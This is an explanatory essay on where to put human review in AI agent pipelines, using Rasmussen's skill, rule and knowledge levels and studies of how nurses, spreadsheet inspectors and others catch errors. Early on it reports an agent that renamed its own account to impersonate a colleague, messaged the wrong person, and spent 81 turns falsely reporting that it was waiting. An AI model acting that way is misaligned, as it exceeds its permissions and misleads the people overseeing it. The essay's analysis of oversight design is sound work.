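# Placing human review in AI agent pipelines by skill, rule and knowledge

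## What does it mean to place human review by the kind of thinking a step needs?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool and reading the result. It is built around a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The tools can be anything software can operate, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment system. Businesses use agents to write code, prepare insurance paperwork and deal with customers. Agents make errors, and some of their actions are hard to undo, so organisations that use them usually have people check part of the work.

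One proposal is to choose which parts of an AI agent's work humans review by the kind of thinking each part needs. It borrows a division of human behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) for designers of industrial control systems. Human reviewers would go mainly to the knowledge-based parts of the agent's work. The division was not designed to show whether reviewers would catch the agent's errors there, so that has to be tested.

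### Pipelines, checkpoints and the limits of checking

An agent pipeline is a task that one or more agents carry out as a sequence of steps, such as reading, deciding, calling a tool and reporting. A checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where a person must review the work before or soon after it takes effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a point where the program pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or some other input. The wider definition also includes a clerk's morning review of the previous day's refunds, if the clerk can still reverse them.

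One argument against checking every step is that it leaves a reviewer little time for each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and contained 98 agent actions, so a reviewer approving every action would have had about 13 seconds for each. The two actions worth stopping, the renaming and the misdirected message, were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

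Reviewers' attention also limits human review. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers in *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding language-model applications to account, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that ceremonial review displaces substantive review when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. These are warnings more than measurements, and *LAAF* notes that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly taken place under simulated conditions.

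The most useful evidence of what organisations do comes from a survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues questioned 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems already in production or in a pilot. Among the 60 respondents who said how far their agent runs alone, 68% reported that it executes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Thirty-one respondents said how their teams judge whether the output is correct, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a second language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules.

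The 74% includes experts who check outputs during development as well as people who approve actions in live use, so it does not mean that three quarters of deployed agents have a checkpoint in every run. The respondents also came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers to take the figures as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed rates. Their study period ended in November 2025. The following summer, Luo and Leon-Garcia cited longer runs, including a 25-hour session by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and jobs lasting several days on Anthropic's Claude Code. Having a person intervene every ten steps is not workable in runs that long.

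The interviewed teams already use human review selectively. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it makes its own choices only within each stage. Some teams have a language model score its confidence in each response, send the low-scoring cases to experts, and have a person read a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Teams can also choose where to put human review by the kind of thinking a step needs.

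### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen, who worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, wrote for engineers whose plants ran automatically most of the time and needed people mainly when something unforeseen went wrong. He wanted to predict how operators would behave in both conditions. The result, now usually called the SRK taxonomy, distinguishes three ways people can control their actions.

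Skill-based behaviour runs automatically after long practice, with little conscious attention. Rasmussen's example is riding a bicycle. The rider only has to form an intention, and usually cannot explain how they stay upright. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. The rule may come from experience or from someone else's instructions, such as a recipe, and the person can normally state it. Often they never spell out the goal, because recognising the situation is enough to bring the rule to mind.

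People use knowledge-based behaviour when they have no stored rule for a situation. They have to state the goal, think up possible plans, and test them against their understanding of how the thing works, either mentally or by trial and error. For example, a cook whose sauce has curdled has to reason about heat and acid if the recipe doesn't cover curdling. The name is a little unfortunate, since a recipe is knowledge too. The defining feature of this level is reasoning from a mental model of the situation.

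Rasmussen matched each level with a way of taking in information. A *signal* is a continuous physical quantity that the person tracks and corrects, like the tilt of the bicycle. A *sign* triggers a stored action, as when the cook hears a kitchen timer and takes out the bread. A *symbol* stands for some property of how a system works, so a person can reason with it. The curdled sauce becomes a symbol once the cook treats it as evidence about temperature.

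Rasmussen illustrated how the same object can play all three parts with a flowmeter, a dial that shows how much liquid is moving through a pipe. An operator who keeps the needle on its set point is using the dial as a signal. An operator who uses it as a sign combines the reading with the valve's position to choose an action. If the needle is off its mark, the operator adjusts the flow when the valve is open and recalibrates the meter when the valve is shut. If the reading is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has no rule left to follow and begins to think about the pipe and whether it might have a leak.

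The level therefore depends on the person and the moment. Rasmussen attributed the difference to the intentions and expectations of the person looking, and he acknowledged that the line between skill and rule is blurred and shifts with training and attention. He also noted that a person typically works at several levels at once. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) adds that control keeps moving between the levels as someone gains expertise. A job that a new employee has to think through can be routine for a colleague with ten years' experience.

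Moving up a level can be hard. Rasmussen drew on testimony to the US Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that partially melted down in 1979. The operators had looked for a rule in a situation that had none. One explained that he had interpreted a high gauge reading using the emergency procedure, and that the procedure assumed the kinds of accident the designers had foreseen. Another described going through several procedures looking for one that fitted, but nobody had written one.

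The taxonomy was originally used in design. Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design* bases a method for building displays on it, with the aim of never forcing an operator to think at a higher level than the task demands. That method is meant to help the person doing the work. We need extra assumptions to use the taxonomy to work out where a second person would notice that the work has gone wrong.

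### From levels to errors

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, linked types of error to Rasmussen's levels in *Performance levels and error types*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*. He began with two types. A slip or lapse is a failure to carry out a sound intention, such as typing the wrong digit or forgetting a step. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong intention or plan. Reason found that these two types did not account for all the evidence, so he used the levels to divide mistakes in two. Slips and lapses belong to skill-based behaviour. Rule-based mistakes come from misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one or failing to apply a good one. Knowledge-based mistakes come from faulty reasoning in a situation that is new to the person.

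Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment, not realising that kidney disease calls for one, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

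Three of those four errors could produce much the same result, a wrong number on a prescription. A pharmacist who sees only the number cannot tell a slip of the pen from a gap in the doctor's understanding. Reason's types classify errors by how they arose, which a reviewer can't always tell from the final output.

Developers also speak of an agent's "skills", but in a different sense from Rasmussen's. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes these skills as reusable packages of procedures, best practices and operating guidance, so the model doesn't have to work out a method each time. A written procedure like this is much closer to Rasmussen's stored rule than to a skill such as riding a bicycle. Below, "skill-based" always has Rasmussen's meaning.

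### The proposal, and a refund agent to try it on

The proposal is to sort the steps of a pipeline by the kind of thinking each would need from a competent person. Automatic checks cover the skill-based and rule-based steps, or a person looks at a small sample of them. The checkpoints, and most of the reviewers' time, go to the knowledge-based steps.

Placing review this way is sensible because software can reliably compare two numbers or test a written condition millions of times, but can do little where nobody has written the condition down. The interviews by Pan and colleagues lend this some support. Coding agents get quick feedback because the code either passes its tests or fails them. An agent handling insurance may get none until money has gone missing or a patient's approval arrives late, and teams doing such work rely on human experts. In human factors engineering, Mary Cummings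 has also used the same taxonomy to allocate work between people and machines.

For example, an agent that handles refund claims for an online shop extracts the amount and the customer's account from the claim, applies the shop's refund policy, judges exceptional cases that the policy does not settle, and releases the payment. The labels in the table are provisional and based on the assumption that an experienced clerk would otherwise do the work.

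| Step | Provisional label | Error a clerk might make | Check under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the amount and account | Skill-based | A slip: a wrong digit, or the account on the next line | Software compares both with the order record |
| Apply the refund policy | Rule-based | A rule-based mistake: the wrong clause for this product | Software tests the policy's fixed conditions; a person reads a small sample |
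| Judge an exceptional case | Knowledge-based | A knowledge-based mistake: missing the fact that matters | A person reviews the case before the agent goes on |
| Release the payment | Skill-based | A slip or lapse: paying twice, or not at all | Software blocks duplicates and amounts above the approved sum |

The last row is a difficult case for the proposal. Releasing a payment takes a clerk no thought, so the proposal leaves it to software, even though that is when the money is sent. AWS instead recommends sorting steps by risk and having the agent pause before high-risk operations, so a large payment might well get its own human check. The two schemes agree about many steps but may differ on this one.

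### Three claims the proposal needs

For the proposal to work, people must first be able to sort an agent's steps reliably. Two engineers who label the same pipeline separately should mostly agree, and the labels should hold from one claim to the next. Suppose the refund agent's policy allows returns within 30 days of purchase, and a customer asks for a refund on day 40 because the shop delivered the heater three weeks late. An agent that simply applies the 30-day rule will refuse, and the claim will never reach the step for exceptional cases, where the reviewer is. The label on the step was accurate for ordinary claims but wrong for this one. The operators at Three Mile Island had the same difficulty, but here there is the added problem that the person who might have noticed is at a later step.

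It is also unclear whose thinking the label describes. Rasmussen classified human behaviour, but a language model may use much the same computation to extract an account number as to weigh a hard case. Calling a step "knowledge-based" can therefore only mean that a person would have had to reason there. Evidence is needed to tell whether the label also describes how the agent handles the step.

The proposal also assumes that the harmful agent errors left after automatic checks are concentrated in the knowledge-based steps. Errors that software will catch, such as a wrong digit, don't justify employing a reviewer. People tend to find knowledge-based steps difficult, but agents may fail at other steps. An agent might reason well about the late heater and then send the money to the wrong account. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe, the damage began when an agent renamed an account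 when it could have looked up a colleague in a directory, a task most people would find easy.

Finally, reviewers have to catch errors better at knowledge-based steps than elsewhere. The measure here is the catch rate, the share of errors present at a checkpoint that the reviewer detects. It combines with the frequency of errors in a simple way. If *p* is the chance that a step contains an error which the automatic checks have missed, *h* the harm that the error would do and *c* the catch rate, then one review of that step prevents, on average, harm of

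*p* × *h* × *c*,

provided that somebody corrects what the reviewer catches. Take two steps with equal harm. At one, 10 runs in 100 contain an error and reviewers detect 30% of them, so 100 reviews yield three catches. At the other, only 4 runs in 100 contain an error but reviewers detect 90%, and 100 reviews yield 3.6. The numbers are invented, but they show that errors can gather at one step while the reviewer does more good at another. The gap widens if the harder step also takes longer to review. Conversely, the proposal can survive a somewhat lower catch rate at knowledge-based steps if the errors there are common or costly enough to make up for it.

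The taxonomy gives the least guidance on the formula's catch rate, partly because reviewers also work at different levels, even on steps with the same label. A reviewer who properly checks the agent's decision on the late heater must reconstruct the case and reason about it, which is knowledge-based work and open to knowledge-based mistakes. A reviewer looking at the two-hundredth such decision of the day may instead take the agent's tidy summary as a sign to click "approve".

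Rasmussen and colleagues argued that keeping a person in the loop in a control room does not by itself prepare that person for rare events, because normal operation gives no practice in the knowledge those events require, and that knowledge decays. They recommended better displays of the underlying process, different training, and work between disturbances that would maintain the operators' understanding. Reviewers of exceptional refunds have one advantage over plant operators, since they handle exceptions every day. But if the agent handles all the ordinary claims, those reviewers may gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which would make exceptions harder to judge.

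Reason's own view of detection suggests a problem with the proposal. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, he calls mistakes "much harder to detect than slips, lapses, trips and fumbles", partly because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been. If that holds for people who review agents, the proposal would have them review the steps where errors are hardest to see.

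## Does the taxonomy predict which human errors get caught?

The taxonomy is a rough guide to which human errors people will catch. People usually catch slips more often than mistakes, both in their own work and in other people's, which agrees with Reason. But catch rates also vary widely among errors of the same type. In one hospital simulation, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors before researchers moved one instruction into the body of a checklist, and 80% afterward. Most of the evidence concerns the taxonomy's broadest division, between slips or lapses and mistakes. Few studies separate rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based ones.

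### Errors people find in their own work

*Human Error Types*, an unsigned online summary of error research, reports that people detect between 75% and 95% of their own skill-based errors, with an average of 86%. It also reports that 61% of errors are skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based. The order reverses when errors are counted per opportunity, because people perform far more skill-based actions than any other kind. A clerk types thousands of digits for every case that needs real thought, so a hard case is much more likely to go wrong than a single digit. These figures are second-hand and are best treated as rough estimates.

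*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a more detailed experiment that Allwood published in 1984. Allwood followed students step by step as they solved mathematical problems, and recorded 327 errors. About six in ten were execution errors, such as miscalculating, and the students spontaneously caught 83% of these. They caught 48% of errors in choosing a solution method and 25% of errors in higher-level mathematics. Skipped steps made up 9% of all errors, and the students noticed none of them.

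Most of this fits the taxonomy, since a miscalculation resembles a slip and a wrong method is a mistake. The skipped steps don't fit as well, because forgetting a step is a lapse, which is skill-based like a slip, yet the students caught most of their miscalculations and none of their skipped steps. Some students may have skipped a step because they didn't know they needed it, which would make the error a mistake.

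A likely explanation is that a miscalculation leaves a visible error. A student who means to multiply six by seven and writes 45 can compare the number with what they intended. A student who skips a step has written nothing wrong, and one who chooses the wrong method will find that their working matches their mistaken plan.

Self-correction also changes which errors are left for a later reviewer. Execution errors were about 60% of the errors Allwood's students made, but 29% of those left at the end. The share of skipped steps rose from 9% to 29%, and the combined share of the two kinds of mathematical mistake rose from about a quarter to 40%. A second person checking human work therefore mostly faces errors that the first person had trouble noticing.

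Professionals have similar trouble when they misread a situation. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) warns that people very rarely detect an omission that comes from such a misreading. It cites Reason's book and David Woods's 1984 study of nuclear operators in simulated emergencies. An operator who has settled on the wrong diagnosis has no reason to notice that they left out an action the right one would have required.

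A task that looks rule-based on paper can still contain a judgement whose errors are hard to notice. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis studied crews in 38 simulated nuclear emergencies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The crews had highly prescriptive procedures but still had to assess the situation for themselves.

### A second nurse at the bedside

Checking by a second person is closer to what happens at a checkpoint. Hospitals have studied it more than most workplaces, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs.

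In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single checking (by one nurse) or double checking (by two) in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The case contained seeded errors, which researchers plant to measure how often people catch them. According to *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, a review by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, nurses using a single check caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and a wrong dose 9% of the time. With a double check, they caught the wrong vial every time and the wrong dose 33% of the time.

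The definition of a check in Pfeiffer (2020) helps explain the gap. A check compares information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. A nurse can catch a wrong vial that way. The dosing error was in the prescription itself, which didn't suit the patient's weight, so the nurse had to think critically about whether the order was right. The second nurse helped catch both errors, but two thirds of the dosing errors still went undetected. Each percentage is based on only about 20 pairs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference in detection between the two errors is large.

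ECRI also lists a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues that tested the instructions given to the second nurse. Ten chemotherapy nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps, which deliver a drug at a set rate. An actor playing a colleague had programmed the pumps. The nurses used their unit's existing checklist for half the pumps and a redesigned one for the rest. The existing checklist had an instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's wristband, but nurses often didn't do it. The redesigned one made that comparison a separate item and added a general reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense.

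| Seeded error | Caught with old checklist | Caught with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 90% (54 of 60) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Drug labelled for another patient | 15% (3 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Label does not match the order | 45% (9 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Order clinically wrong for this patient | 0% (0 of 30) | 0% (0 of 30) |

The taxonomy would predict the result in the last row. To catch a clinically wrong order, nurses had to compare it with what they knew about chemotherapy and the patient, and a reminder to think did not help. They spent about two minutes on each pump, which is little time to judge whether a treatment is appropriate, so we can't tell from this result how many of these errors they would have caught in a review designed to find them.

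The wrong-patient errors are harder to explain by level. Comparing the name on a wristband with the name on a label takes no special reasoning under either checklist. The same nurses went from missing most of these errors to catching most of them because the new checklist included an instruction to look at the right moment. This 65-percentage-point change within one error type is larger than the 45-point gap in detection rates between the wrong vial and the wrong dose for a nurse checking alone in the trial by Douglass and colleagues.

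The actor also made these errors deliberately, so nobody had slipped or reasoned badly. Calling one a slip can only mean that errors like it usually come from slips. Most experiments with seeded errors have this limitation. They test whether people catch errors that *look like* slips or mistakes.

People also often failed at routine checks in other simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, from December 2025, 60% of participants noticed that the name on a wristband did not match the electronic record, 63% noticed an expired drug, and 55% noticed a documented allergy. Physicians were more likely than the others to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates. So whether an error gets caught depends partly on whose job it normally is to look for it.

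A second check also works better for some people than for others. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 opportunities to detect a seeded error. Independent double checks, in which each nurse checks the drug, dose and other details separately, caught 77.7% of errors, against 66.3% for single checks. They took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

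All of that gain came from experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63.2% in single checks to 82.5% in double checks. The rate for nurses with less than five years' experience fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These nurses did worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, which suggests that some relied on the second checker.

Hospitals may not get even this much from a double-check policy. The Partnership Centre for Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* describes a field study in which nurses usually did the double checks their hospital required, but did not do them independently. They relied largely on colleagues to prompt them, and the researchers found no significant association between the required checks and medication errors.

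### Inspecting a spreadsheet

Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because researchers have studied their errors by type for decades. Nurses can often compare two documents, but a person inspecting a spreadsheet may have no second source, and a wrong formula usually produces an ordinary-looking number.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups caught 83%. The students found no new errors in the meetings and only pooled what they had already found. One group left out an error that a member had caught. Pooling helped most with the errors that were hardest for individuals to find.

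*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) breaks down the results of that experiment by error type. People caught close to 90% of mechanical errors, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell, when the formula was short. They caught a far smaller share of logic errors, omissions, and mechanical errors in long formulas. A person can make the same slip in a short or long formula, so the skill-based label doesn't explain why catch rates differ between the two.

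According to *Spreadsheet Errors*, people who are proofreading catch nearly 90% of misspellings that produce a nonword, but only about 70% of those that produce a different real word. Typing "theb" for "then" is the same kind of slip as typing "them", but a reader can see that "theb" is wrong without reading the rest of the sentence.

The most direct comparison of slips and mistakes uses errors that people made by accident. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) uses 44 spreadsheets, with 97 errors in total, that business students had built from a written description of a company's finances. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained errors.

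The inspectors caught 69% of execution errors, which correspond to slips and lapses, and 48% of planning errors, or mistakes. Reason's account predicts this order, but the size of the gap is uncertain. There were only 16 execution errors, so one more or one fewer catch would have changed that rate by about six percentage points. The catches reported for the two types also add up to 50, while the paper gives a total of 54.

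The absolute numbers are more favourable to the proposal. Of the 97 errors, 81 were planning errors. The inspectors found 39 of these and only 11 execution errors, so the greater number of planning errors made up for their lower catch rate, provided that they did as much harm as execution errors.

An earlier experiment contradicts the usual order. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 study by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with an average of almost seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 seeded errors. They found a variable missing from a formula 58% of the time, arithmetic done in the wrong order 57% of the time, and a typing error in the data only 32% of the time. Readers can check a formula's logic from the formula itself, but a wrong digit in a column of figures can be impossible to recognise without the original document.

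The same experiments cast doubt on leaving all the slips to software. In Anderson's study, automatic tools found numbers stored as text 82% of the time, against 15% for people, but never found the typing error in the data. Aurigemma and Panko tried two tools on the accidental errors. Five students examined what each tool had flagged and recorded only five useful warnings out of 970 opportunities. Three of those five concerned execution errors.

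Aurigemma and Panko report that Powell, Baker and Lawson got much better results from automatic tools in 2008. In 50 spreadsheets from real businesses, human inspection accounted for only 17.8% of the errors found, and tools accounted for most of the rest. But the inspectors spent a little over three hours on each spreadsheet and did not discuss it with its author, so they may have missed many planning errors. The percentages include only errors that were found, so any that both the inspectors and the tools missed did not count against the tools.

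The refund agent's automatic check on amounts depends on the shop's order record. If the record is missing, or the agent took the amount from a customer's letter that nothing else confirms, a wrong digit may get past both the software and the reviewer.

### Turning the levels into curves

Engineers have also used the three levels to predict how quickly people will respond. In 1984 Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic developed the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model for the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States. Safety analysts use it to estimate the chance that nuclear plant operators will fail to act in time.

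The analyst first decides whether the action is skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based, then estimates the median time that operators need for it. This is the time within which half of them would respond. The analyst adjusts the median for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of their displays:

*T*½ = *T*nominal × (1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)(1 + *K*₃).

Each *K* is zero in standard conditions, positive if the condition slows people down and negative if it helps them. If *t* is the time available, the chance of no response by then is

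*P*(*t*) = exp{ −[ (*t*/*T*½ − *B*) / *A* ]^*C* }.

The coefficients *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the level. The last column of the table gives the result when operators have twice their median response time.

| Level | *A* | *B* | *C* | Chance of no response at *t* = 2*T*½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8% |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18.9% |

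For a rule-based action, for example, (2 − 0.6) / 0.601 is about 2.33. Raising that to the power 0.9 gives 2.14, and exp(−2.14) is about 0.118. All three curves give a 50% chance that the action is unfinished at its median time, but the chance then falls at different rates. After the same multiple of its own median time, a knowledge-based action is much more likely to be unfinished than a skill-based one.

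The choice of label can change the estimated chance of failure more than 40-fold. Suppose a crew would normally take a median of 25 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic system fails, and the stress of a potential emergency adds 28%, raising the median to 32 seconds. With 79 seconds available, the skill-based curve gives about a 0.3% chance of no response in that time. An analyst who labelled the same action knowledge-based would get about 12.6%. Kohlhepp (2005) identified 13 areas in which analysts doing this sort of work must use their own judgement, including the choice of label.

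The Electric Power Research Institute tested the model in its Operator Reliability Experiments. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, reported that the model's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and needed more work. This is limited support for giving each level its own curve. A later method, HCR/ORE, ideally uses response times measured in simulators of the plant being analysed, though analysts may use expert judgement or general data instead.

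Even if the curves had fitted perfectly, they would not give catch rates, because HCR estimates only whether operators respond in time. It ignores misdiagnosis, so a crew that promptly does the wrong thing does not count as a failure. HCR would be relevant to a reviewer working to a deadline. Suppose the refund agent pays an exceptional claim after ten minutes unless a clerk stops it, and the median clerk needs five minutes to decide. On the knowledge-based curve, about 19% of decisions would come too late. The coefficients come from nuclear operations, so this figure is only an illustration.

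### What carries over to a reviewer of an AI agent

The rates at which people detect their own errors apply least to reviewing agents. A person who makes a slip knows what they meant to do and can notice that something else happened. A reviewer of an agent has to get the intended result from another source, such as the customer's request or the company's policy. People catch about 86% of their own skill-based errors, but that doesn't mean a reviewer will catch 86% of an agent's wrong digits.

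Allwood's students corrected most of their own execution errors, so a later checker would have seen a different mix of errors. The same may still apply to agents, since many test and revise their work before a person sees it. A reviewer's workload therefore depends on which errors remain, and people's self-correction rates don't predict an agent's.

The studies in which a second person did the checking are closer to the reviewer's situation, because that person had not done the original work. They suggest that reviewers will catch more errors when they have a specific comparison to make and can see both sources. For the refund agent, the screen could show the customer's claim beside the order record, with a prompt for the clerk to confirm that the account numbers match. The chemotherapy results suggest that a general request to review the claim carefully would be much less effective.

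No single document gives the clerk the right answer for an exceptional refund. The closest parallels are Douglass's dosing error and White's clinical errors, and nurses missed most or all of them. But those nurses were giving drugs under time pressure, whereas a company could give an experienced clerk 20 minutes and the whole case file. The studies are therefore good evidence that a quick check on a knowledge-based step will not achieve much, but weaker evidence about what a longer review could do.

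In the field study of mandatory double checks, the second nurse often let the first one prompt the answer. A clerk who reads the agent's recommendation before opening the claim is in much the same position. Asking the clerk to decide first and then compare with the recommendation would make the check more independent, but it would take longer.

Simulations may still overestimate catch rates in live work. The 2026 medication trial had 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, far more than a clerk would meet if the refund agent made one error in every hundred claims. People who check mostly correct work for months may look less carefully, and automation may make them less careful still. But accidental and seeded errors can be caught at similar rates. The overall rate of 56% in Aurigemma and Panko's study was similar to the rates in earlier spreadsheet experiments with seeded errors.

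When a reviewer catches an error, someone still has to correct it. Panko describes an experiment in which students built spreadsheets in teams, and sometimes one member pointed out an error but the others ignored the warning. Panko and Halverson called these Cassandra errors, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Teams were much better at removing errors that were obvious once mentioned. A reviewer of exceptional refunds will often be disputing a judgement, and the fault may not be obvious to anyone else, so the reviewer needs the authority to stop the payment.

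Finally, Panko doubts that anybody can tell from a finished spreadsheet whether an error came from rule-based or knowledge-based thinking. Rasmussen had evidence of how people were thinking because his original studies involved watching experienced electricians work. Even the simpler division between mechanical and logic errors can be uncertain. Panko and Halverson agreed on the type of almost all 209 errors in one experiment, but disagreed about three students who had *added* expenses to revenue to calculate income. One researcher thought the students had misunderstood the calculation, and the other thought they had entered it wrongly. After discussion, they classified the errors as mechanical.

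## Can the steps of an agent's work be sorted into the three kinds?

Engineers can sort the obvious steps of a pipeline, but they are likely to disagree about many of the rest. Even people trained to classify errors have trouble telling skill-based errors from decision errors. Panko and Halverson could examine finished spreadsheets, but someone placing checkpoints has to label the steps before the agent runs. That person must first decide whose work the labels describe.

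### Doing a step and checking it

A label could describe how a person would do the step, how the agent does it, or what a reviewer must do to check it. The proposal uses the first, but the harm a review prevents (*p* × *h* × *c*) depends on the other two, because the chance of an error (*p*) depends on how the agent works and the catch rate (*c*) depends on what the reviewer has to do.

Suppose the shop's manager asks the refund agent how much money went back to customers in March, broken down by product. The agent has to write a database query, which is knowledge-based work because a person would need to reason about how the tables of orders, returns and payments fit together. Checking the result can be much easier. If the accounts department already has a total for March, the reviewer can add up the agent's figures and compare the two. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but a match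 is weaker evidence that the query is right, because a query that counts some kettle refunds as heater refunds would still give the right total.

A person can copy an account number with hardly any thought, but mistakes are hard to spot because a wrong number looks much like a right one. Some account numbers contain check digits that expose typing errors, but these don't catch a valid number that belongs to another customer. Checking the number against a second record is as easy as copying it, but if the reviewer has no second record, careful thought doesn't help.

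| Step | Level for a person doing it | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query for March refunds by product | Knowledge-based | A simple comparison for the total; reasoning for the breakdown |
| Copy an account number | Skill-based | A simple comparison, but only with a second record |
| Apply the 30-day limit | Rule-based | Comparing two dates, unless a fact outside the rule matters |
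| Judge the claim for the late heater | Knowledge-based | Reconstructing the case and reasoning about it |

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, separates rules that a fixed check can settle from rules that need a judge. Rhodes points out that this has little to do with difficulty, since a fixed check can be tedious and a judgement can be obvious to anyone who reads the case. One rule can also need both. In Rhodes's example, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. An engineer would have to split that step in two before labelling it.

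### What is familiar to a language model?

A task's level in Rasmussen's scheme changes with experience, so whoever labels a step has to assume how familiar the task is to the person doing it. *Development of the major trauma case review tool* (Curtis, Mitchell and colleagues, 2017) describes a form for reviewing the care of badly injured children, which uses familiarity in this way to sort clinicians' errors.

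A task could be familiar to a language model in at least three ways. The model's training text may have contained many similar tasks, its instructions may include a procedure for this one, or the agent may have notes from earlier runs. The same step can count as skill, rule or knowledge depending on which kind of familiarity is meant. Refund policies are common in published text, but this shop's policy may appear only in the agent's instructions, and the late heater may appear in neither. Unlike a clerk, who gets better with practice, a model with fixed parameters gains nothing from the refunds it handles unless the surrounding software saves something from them.

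Engineers can read the instructions and the notes, but they often can't inspect the training text. Even if they could, familiarity with a task might not lead a model to make the same errors as a person. A practised clerk can mistype a number while thinking about something else, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model to copy numbers carelessly because it has copied so many. Classifying a step by how a person would do it may therefore help little in predicting how often the agent gets it wrong.

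### Adding uncertainty and expertise

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Mary Cummings (2014) divides work between people and machines by uncertainty as well as by the three levels of skill, rule and knowledge. Uncertainty arises when nobody can determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. She also adds a fourth level, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions. In her example, a pilot with thousands of uneventful flying hours is less of an expert than one who has handled many system failures in the same number of hours.

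Cummings then ranked the levels by how well they suit automation. Skill-based tasks, such as keeping an aircraft on its heading and altitude, are the best candidates if the sensors are reliable and give feedback on errors. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. In knowledge-based work, automation can help organise, filter and combine data. For tasks that need expertise, Cummings considered human reasoning superior, with the computer as a teammate. She also described the levels as a continuum without clear thresholds, which makes it harder to give each step a single label.

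Her later account is closer to the proposal. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she said that machines could fully take over tasks at the lower end of the scale, with people stepping in only when a problem arose, but that humans had to be in the loop where uncertainty was likely. *Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) offers the framework to help people from various technical backgrounds think about how to divide the work. The framework is for deciding who should do a task, so we can't use it to judge whether a person would notice an error after a machine has done the task.

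AI progress has made the upper half of the ranking out of date. In 2014 Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, was for the time being "outside the realm of computers". She also wrote that optimisation programs could consider only the variables their designers had identified. As of late 2026, agents plan and debug software for hours at a time, and for much of that work they have no stored rule to follow. A language model can also use a customer's remark about a late delivery even if no designer provided a field for it. A company can therefore no longer justify a human check at a knowledge-based step by saying that machines can't do such work.

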